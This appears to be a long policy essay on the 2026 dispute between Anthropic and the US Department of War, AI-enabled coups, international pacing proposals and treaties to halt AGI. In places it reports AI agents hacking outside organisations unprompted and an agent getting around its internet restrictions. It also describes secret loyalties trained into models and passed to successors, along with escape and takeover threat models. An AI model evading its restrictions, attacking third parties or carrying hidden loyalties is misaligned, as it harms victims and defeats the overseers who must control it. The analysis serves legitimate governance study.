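
Civilian decision support works only if the developer and the government agree on what the AI is for. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, couldn't. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two kinds of use, and the department labelled the company a risk to national security.

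Claude isn't an AGI, but anyone who wants to put an aligned AGI at a government's disposal will face the same question of which orders the system should refuse. Handing an intent-aligned system to a government changes whose orders it follows, but doesn't answer that question.

### Two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous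 warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract include such a clause.

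Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that weapons which select and attack targets without a human might one day be critical to national defence, but thought today's models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but it had not accepted. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of every American's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

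Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, and the department could try to answer it with test results. But better models would strengthen the objection to surveillance because they could infer more from the same records, and only new legislation could answer that objection.

### The government's response

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei objected that these threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

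On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter was narrower. Amodei interpreted it in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. Civilian agencies still cut off access within days. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full measures stood.

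Officials did not act as if they thought Claude was sabotaged. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed the memo that justified the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The military also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. This continued use doesn't prove that the fear was insincere, because replacing deeply embedded software takes time, but that reason doesn't easily explain Michael's email.

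### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it accepted use of its technology for all lawful purposes but said the technology must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions about people, as in a social credit system.

The contract language OpenAI published was less absolute than that list. It barred AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract referred to these rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't weaken it. Even so, the limit is no stricter than the rules were that day. After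 public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI also relied on technical control. It would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic had demanded, but it kept more of the control that an API provides. Anthropic had no way to check whether the department followed its terms. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works because the relevant uses are classified.

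### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier might manipulate a system, whatever its motive |
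| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. The department could choose any supplier it liked, but it had not shown that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before officials acted. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought the company could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of its technology.

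The appeals court majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it did not think they mattered. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said Anthropic already builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. The majority reasoned that the department could therefore reasonably fear Anthropic would design a model to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had seen no evidence of malice and had called the supply chain risk designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

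The ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

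The designation under § 4713 was still in force going into December 2026. The department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for war activities. He also said that Anthropic prohibits battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The court record describes a much narrower disagreement, in which Anthropic objected to only two uses and Claude already helped with operational planning.

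### Should officials or the developer decide?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but they have no such power over Amodei. If a company can forbid a lawful military operation, an unelected executive shares in decisions the Constitution gives to elected officials. Another executive might use the same power for worse reasons, such as protecting sales in a country the United States is fighting.

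An army also needs to know in advance what its tools will do. People can disagree about what terms such as "mass surveillance" cover, and a commander can't settle that disagreement in the middle of an operation. Michael claimed in court that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also considered the government's concerns about the reliability of Claude's supply legitimate, although it considered the designation legally weak.

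The case for Anthropic starts from the ordinary freedom to decline work. An engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse may refuse to build it even if the government has approved the plans. Developers also know things about their models that officials may not, including how the models fail. Anthropic did not claim a right to stop the department from using another company's AI, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. He also denied seeking a role in operational decisions, saying the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

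Both positions allow the company to decline and the government to buy elsewhere. The dispute became serious because the government also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. But buying elsewhere only works while there are several good suppliers. If only one company had AGI and refused to supply it, the government could not get it elsewhere and would be much more likely to threaten to compel the company.

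### Contract, training and law

Anthropic could not enforce its contract through software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the department has installed a Claude model on a classified system, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A monitor in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company would probably learn of a breach only from an official or a leak. It could then sue or withhold its next model. A developer that installs a model this way gives up most of the control an API provides, even though the weights aren't released publicly.

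When Anthropic trains a model to refuse certain requests, the refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring how the model is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Department of Defense tests each new model before approving it and can look for unwanted refusals, but it can't test every order it may one day give, so it can't rule out a refusal at a bad moment. Citizens who fear surveillance may see such a refusal as a safeguard, but an officer who needs the system to obey sees it as a defect. Under the appeals court's reading, it can also be grounds for excluding the supplier.

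The law binds officials whichever company they buy from, and legislators can change it openly. But it tends to lag behind technology, as with government purchases of personal data. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, somebody also has to decide what is lawful. An agency's own lawyers usually make that decision, and a court may not review their opinion until years later, if at all.

When these limits conflicted in 2026, the contract did not hold. The department replaced Anthropic, and would have lost any refusals trained into Anthropic's model as well. Nobody tested whether the government could force a developer to retrain its model, because Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act.

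### Rulers who no longer need people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why it matters whether a government's AI can refuse. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can seize or keep power alone. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and enough of the population to go along.
2. These people can refuse, and the fear that they will has deterred or defeated many attempts to take power.
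3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, including fighting, administration and surveillance.
4. A leader who controls that AI would no longer need their consent.
5. A small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power in a country where this would previously have been impossible.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 12%. If AI replaces 18 of the commanders and obeys every order, that chance rises to 81%. These figures are illustrative, but a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone to make a coup much harder to stop. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so if one copy obeys an order, the others probably will too.

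Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could come about. First, a head of state could openly build a workforce of AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than to the law. Second, somebody could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, which would behave normally until the person it serves needs it. If that model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, designing weapons or breaking into computers. The plotters could be politicians, military officers or executives of an AI company.

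The system obeys somebody in all three cases, and it deceives the people it appears to serve only in the secret loyalty case. All three are cases of the bad principal problem, so better intent alignment would make the coup easier.

They propose safeguards for both developers and governments:

- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, including the developer's own executives.
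- Outside experts should inspect models for secret loyalties, and developers should protect the training process against their own staff.
- Developers should publish what their systems can do and give several independent bodies access to powerful capabilities.
- Governments should require AI in the armed forces to obey the law, and should buy it from more than one developer.
- Legislatures and courts should have AI of their own, so that they can supervise an executive that uses it.

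Hegseth's "all lawful uses" clause in principle allows a model to refuse to help with a coup, because a coup is illegal. But people who seize power usually claim to be acting legally. A president who cancels an election will probably have a lawyer's opinion that an emergency permits it. If the model accepts that opinion, it won't refuse to help, and if it rejects the opinion, it has overruled the government on a question of law, which is what the department feared Anthropic's models might do.

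One way to reduce this conflict is to agree in advance on a short list of orders the system must refuse, and write it into law. Officials would then set the limits instead of the developer, and the department could test whether the model follows them before relying on it. This would work best for flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a legislature, and would help much less with a gradual extension of surveillance in which each step looks reasonable.

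### Friederich's alternative to intent alignment

The philosopher Simon Friederich doubts that safeguards around an obedient system would hold for long. In *Symbiosis, not alignment* (2023), he argues that intent-aligned AGI would itself create catastrophic risks because it concentrates power in its operators. Even if the first operators are decent, others will follow them, and given enough time, someone would almost certainly exploit this power, possibly causing human extinction or a permanent dystopia. Herd's argument about the spread of AGI also relies on accumulating risk, but Friederich's applies even if there is only one AGI with a succession of owners.

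He proposes that if liberal democracies allow AGI at all, they should develop it as a social project across generations. The AGI would live in symbiosis with people instead of carrying out any operator's wishes. He calls his ideas about what this would look like tentative, and also considers whether intent-aligned AGI might be a useful step toward it.

The proposal would remove the position that an ambitious leader most wants to capture. But it needs a lot of time, which a developer with a few months' lead doesn't have. If developers use intent-aligned AGI as an intermediate step, the dangerous period Friederich describes comes first, and the AGI's operators then have to give up their power voluntarily. The proposed system would also be hard to correct if its designers had made a mistake, as would Byrnes's non-corrigible defenders.

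A government might not accept such a system either. A symbiotic AGI would be designed to refuse some official orders, and the appeals court held that the department may exclude a supplier because the supplier could build in such refusals. An AGI that served society rather than the executive would need a legislature to protect its independence, much as laws protect judges from being dismissed by the governments they rule against.

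### Private control concentrates power too

The obvious reply to both arguments is that keeping AGI away from governments leaves it with companies. Anthropic's executives chose which two uses to refuse, and nobody outside the company had a vote. If they had chosen differently, the department would have had no reason to object, and the public might never have heard about it. A company with the only AGI could build up its own military or political power, or train the models it sold to the state to be secretly loyal to its chief executive.

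*AI-Enabled Coups* withstands this reply because it treats executives as possible plotters and proposes dividing access instead of moving it from the state to companies. Friederich's argument does too, because it applies to any operator. The reply does count against the idea that a developer's veto is enough, since a veto protects the public only as long as the developer has good judgement and can bear the consequences of using it.

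In 2026 the state was clearly the stronger side. It cut Anthropic off from much of the government within days and threatened its trade with thousands of other companies, while Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude. Anthropic could still appeal to the courts, where employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its behalf in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's defence therefore relied on judges and employees who were free to disagree with those in power, and whose work AGI might one day do.

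A company with an AGI might be far stronger than Anthropic was, so it makes sense to limit both the company and the government. For example, a government could be required to get the developer's cooperation to change a military model, and the developer could be required to get approval from an independent public body to change what the model refuses to do. This would protect against abuse by either of them alone, but not against abuse they planned together. It would also slow both down in an emergency.

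### Does any of this stop a misaligned AGI?

None of the contract terms that Anthropic, OpenAI or the court made public require the department to look for misaligned AGI projects, share alignment methods or intervene against a dangerous developer. Anthropic and the department argued about what the military may do to people with an AI that works as intended. Amodei argued for supplying the military on the grounds that democracies need AI to defend themselves and defeat autocratic adversaries. His argument might also apply to an adversary's misaligned AGI, but he was writing about countries.

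Some permitted uses could still help. An agency that uses Claude to analyse foreign intelligence could look for a secret training project, and an agency with strong offensive cyber tools could disrupt it. Either would raise *s*, but only if officials chose to use the tools that way. The government's discussions with Anthropic about Mythos, which defenders use to repair critical software, come closest to contributing directly.

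The limit on autonomous weapons offers some protection of a different kind. If people must approve each attack, a misaligned model inside the armed forces has less power to misuse, and so does an outside system that breaks into their networks. But this limits the damage in only one army, and another country could still build such a model and give it weapons.

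## A coalition with a lead, or an agreed slowdown: Amodei's two proposals

Rules for one country's army can't stop another country from building a misaligned AGI. Amodei, whose company refused the Department of Defense's terms, has proposed two ways of dealing with AI developed abroad. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted democracies to get ahead quickly and use their lead. By September 2026, he wanted them to slow down while still keeping China behind.

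### A coalition of democracies

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what AI could do for health, science and poor countries. In a part on peace and government, Amodei worried that AI would not favour democracy by itself, and suggested an *entente* strategy:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries.
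2. It uses this AI to become militarily superior.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to other countries if they support the coalition.
4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated and eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

Success would lower *n*, because the adversaries would give up competing. But Amodei was thinking about autocracies, and none of these steps deals with a careless company inside the coalition. Haste could also cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, ten projects with a 10% risk each and no defence gave a 35% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the coalition persuades five of them to stop, the chance rises to 59%. But if the other five cut their testing short to stay ahead and each one's risk doubles to 20%,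 the chance falls to 33%.

The coalition's members would also have to use their military superiority well. When Amodei returned to the idea in a later essay, the magazine Current Affairs objected that he divided the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and was offering his technology to an American government that had just invaded another country. Davidson and colleagues' work on coups describes another danger, that a leader with overwhelming military AI could turn it on the coalition's own voters.

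The strategy also requires democracies to have a lead already. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Amodei defended export controls on chips as a way to keep democracies at the forefront, rather than to protect American companies from competition. In a later paper about American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic called democracies' lead in computing power substantial and said the main task was not to squander it.

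### A race that everyone loses

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), argued that this strategy would harm American security whatever one thinks of China. A lead in AGI is useful only to someone who can control the AGI. Tegmark thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and a race would leave them less time to learn. Everyone would then lose control, whichever country finished first.

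Tegmark proposed that the United States and China each forbid uncontrollable AGI for their own protection, as they forbid unsafe medicines, while continuing to develop AI tools that people can control. They could then press other countries to do the same. His proposal doesn't require the two governments to like each other, but both have to believe that AGI could escape their control.

If somebody has already aligned an AGI, Tegmark's objection is much weaker against that system. But a coalition has to start racing long before it knows whether it will succeed at alignment. Bauschard (2026) made a related point about Amodei's later essay, asking in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

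A small model shows why beliefs matter so much. Suppose two countries can race or pause. If only one races and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other loses W. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so these gains and losses cancel out on average. Any race also has a chance *r* of ending in loss of control, which costs each country L. When the other side pauses, racing is worse than pausing only if

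r > W / (W + L)

If W is 50 and L is 200, the threshold is 20%. A government that puts the risk at 10% will race even if it trusts its rival completely, while one that puts it at 30% would rather both paused. But in this model, pausing alone doesn't make the race safer, so even a government that fears the risk will race if its rival does, and agreement requires trust as well as fear. Doubling W to 100 raises the threshold to 33%, so leaders who exaggerate the value of winning make agreement harder.

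In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha describes a fuller model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The model adds the gap in capabilities between the leader and the laggard, and uncertainty about whether winning brings any prize. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to Sinha, the model implies that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't end it.

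### Would rivals let the coalition win?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang raised another problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that builds superintelligence could use it to disarm its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger them too. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin by spying on it and secretly interfering with its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them.

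Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, so a state should expect an open bid for dominance to fail and should not attempt one. The entente would break down between its first two steps, because an adversary that expects to lose its defences won't wait for a share of the benefits. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making the standoff more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack.

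Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come earlier, when a rival can only estimate how close the project is. This is hard to judge because the decisive progress may come from a better algorithm running in an existing data centre. An attack on hardware also leaves copies of the model elsewhere, so it may only delay the project, and the victim may retaliate. The other side may not believe a threat that could lead to nuclear war. Attackers could also act on bad intelligence and start a war over a project that was nowhere near dominance.

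A coalition could reduce its rivals' incentive to attack by letting them inspect its projects and by sharing benefits before it has won. That would make the entente more like an arms-control agreement, and the coalition would give up some of the superiority that was supposed to make its offer hard to refuse.

### What Amodei changed

Amodei moved towards a slowdown gradually. In January 2026, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. He still wanted an alliance of democracies protected by supply chains and export controls, a position that The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described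 as Cold War logic applied to AI.

Amodei then became convinced that moving carefully was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

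He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to learning human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and break into computers, so there was now something useful to do with extra time. His new theory of change runs as follows:

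1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with roughly the access of an employee, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law would forbid this.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.
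4. Developers use the time to improve alignment, security and testing.
5. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities is enough to greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei still wants to restrict China's access to chips and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly and turn its lead into military strength, but now he wants it to use part of the lead to improve safety, in order to lower *q*, the risk from each project.

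How much it helps depends on how many projects take part. If all ten projects in the earlier example lower their risk from 10% to 1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 35% to 90%. If only five do, it rises to 56%.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes another way to influence companies that haven't agreed to anything. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "race to the top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

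### How much delay can a lead buy?

If a leader is nine months ahead of its rival and halves its speed while the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after 18 months. By then the leader has made nine months of progress instead of 18, so it has gained nine months for safety work. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after nine months, and the leader has again gained nine months. However it slows down, a leader that wants to stay ahead can gain at most the length of its lead.

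Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Using the whole lead would therefore provide, at best, the low end of the year or two he wants. This explains why he combines pacing with export controls. If controls slowed a rival to 75% of full speed, it would need 36 months to catch up with a leader working at half speed, and the leader would gain 18 months. Rivals that depend on copying American models might also slow down when those models improve more slowly.

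Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks even this would be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help. He thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, which makes an agreement with China close to unavoidable.

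China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen) reports that the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" against China. The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), agrees that China would never accept permanent second place. He therefore wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to obtain a deal that slows both countries. Under his proposal, unlike Amodei's September position, the pressure on China would end if China agreed to slow down.

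Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies can't contain risks as large as those Amodei describes. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. This might make an agreement more legitimate, but Amodei feared a much more dangerous swarm after six to twelve months, and the process could hardly be ready by then.

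### Commitments made in 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI traced one attack to its agents only after the victim detected an intrusion, and Anthropic found three by reviewing old test records.

Misconfigured tests explain part of this, but these companies had still misjudged either what their models would do or how well the models were isolated. A developer that learns about an attack afterwards can't have much confidence in its judgement that a system is aligned enough to deploy.

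Companies and governments responded with the following measures.

| Measure in 2026 | What it commits anyone to | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Halting some work on OpenAI's own models | OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI | The two companies |
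| US–China dialogue, September | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and more talks | Nobody |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at six companies | Nobody, because it has no legal force |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Starting to train one model at least six weeks later | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic |

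The July letter asked for government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Axios reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it was pausing all other work with tools on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but each company decided for itself when the danger was great enough to stop and what would make it safe to resume.

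Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Around the same time, he and President Xi agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for the other's cyberattack, but it doesn't require either government to prevent the escape. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown less than two weeks earlier, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

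Independent evaluators have done the most so far to let outsiders check companies' claims. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to review its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A regulator would need such figures from every leading company to limit the speed of progress.

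But the evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Sinha points out that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas the AI companies invite their own evaluators, sign contracts with them and keep a narrow power to redact their findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have already given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, to protect their intellectual property. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them.

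Agreements between companies raise a different worry, that a rule requiring expensive certificates for advanced models may protect the companies that already have them. Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded Trump to drop a proposed self-regulatory body because it would entrench the three leading companies. The opposite argument, that liability and customers' choices are enough to discipline developers, is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents attacked a third party and OpenAI's customers did not have to consider its losses.

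### Six weeks and ninety days

Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training a model, from November to January so it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It said it would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about whether the pause was a real sacrifice. One suspected that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have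 contributed.

Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks, so they can start the training run with better methods than they would have had in November.

He expects more from the waiting period, which keeps a new model out of the research that produces its successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland's model predicts that continuing this as AI research became increasingly automated would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the point at which it can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

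Amodei wants legislation to require a period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these numbers are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even a five-month delay is less than half of the extra year at the low end of Amodei's range.

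Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what else the law should do, and neither's proposal had become law by December. Amodei would let the government block models that pass a capability threshold without matching progress in safety. Someone would have to judge whether a model is safe enough, which developers have found hard to do with their own systems. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check such a limit without deciding whether a model was aligned.

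### Halting development

Every plan for using an aligned AGI fails if nobody can build one, or if developers wrongly believe they have built one. Some researchers therefore prefer to halt development, which requires neither an aligned AGI nor a reliable test for alignment. A halt has the same purpose as a pivotal act but needs governments to agree to it, and it would reduce *n* to about zero while it lasted.

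MIRI researchers proposed such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could continue to use existing AI. The researchers believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time. They acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to do so, and that further progress in AI could make the treaty less effective.

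Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would start with national laws. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposed that American regulators register every training run above 10²⁵ computing operations. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had set the threshold ten times higher. He also wanted chip manufacturers to build safeguards into hardware for clusters that can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. A cluster at that speed would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the hardware rule would cover most machines that could finish such a run in a reasonable time.

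Better algorithms would gradually undermine any fixed limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, after two years a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce what takes 9 × 10²⁵ today. The limit would have to keep falling, and would eventually affect many more computers and ordinary researchers. MIRI's proposed treaty therefore restricts research as well as hardware, but a few people working on an algorithm are much harder to find than a data centre.

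Arms control has had most success with things inspectors can see. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei has compared limits on AI's self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, but Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast an AI is improving. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

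This objection also applies to a halt, but it may be more serious for a slowdown. Inspectors enforcing a halt have to establish that no large training run is taking place. A slowdown permits some runs, so its inspectors have to measure how much progress those runs make. Either agreement would need inspections or monitoring built into the chips, and a body like Karnofsky's international agency to interpret the results.

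Monitoring deters cheating only if it makes the expected payoff from cheating negative. In the model with W = 50 and L = 200, suppose both governments put the chance of losing control at 10%. Without monitoring, each would race. A state that cheats undetected expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25. If the other state detects the cheating and starts racing too, the cheater expects to lose 20. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 56%, so imperfect monitoring could sustain the agreement.

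But a government that sees no danger loses nothing from this. If it were caught, it would only be back in the race it wanted, unless other countries also punished it with trade restrictions or the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the dispute is mostly about verification and China; otherwise, it is about how dangerous AI is.

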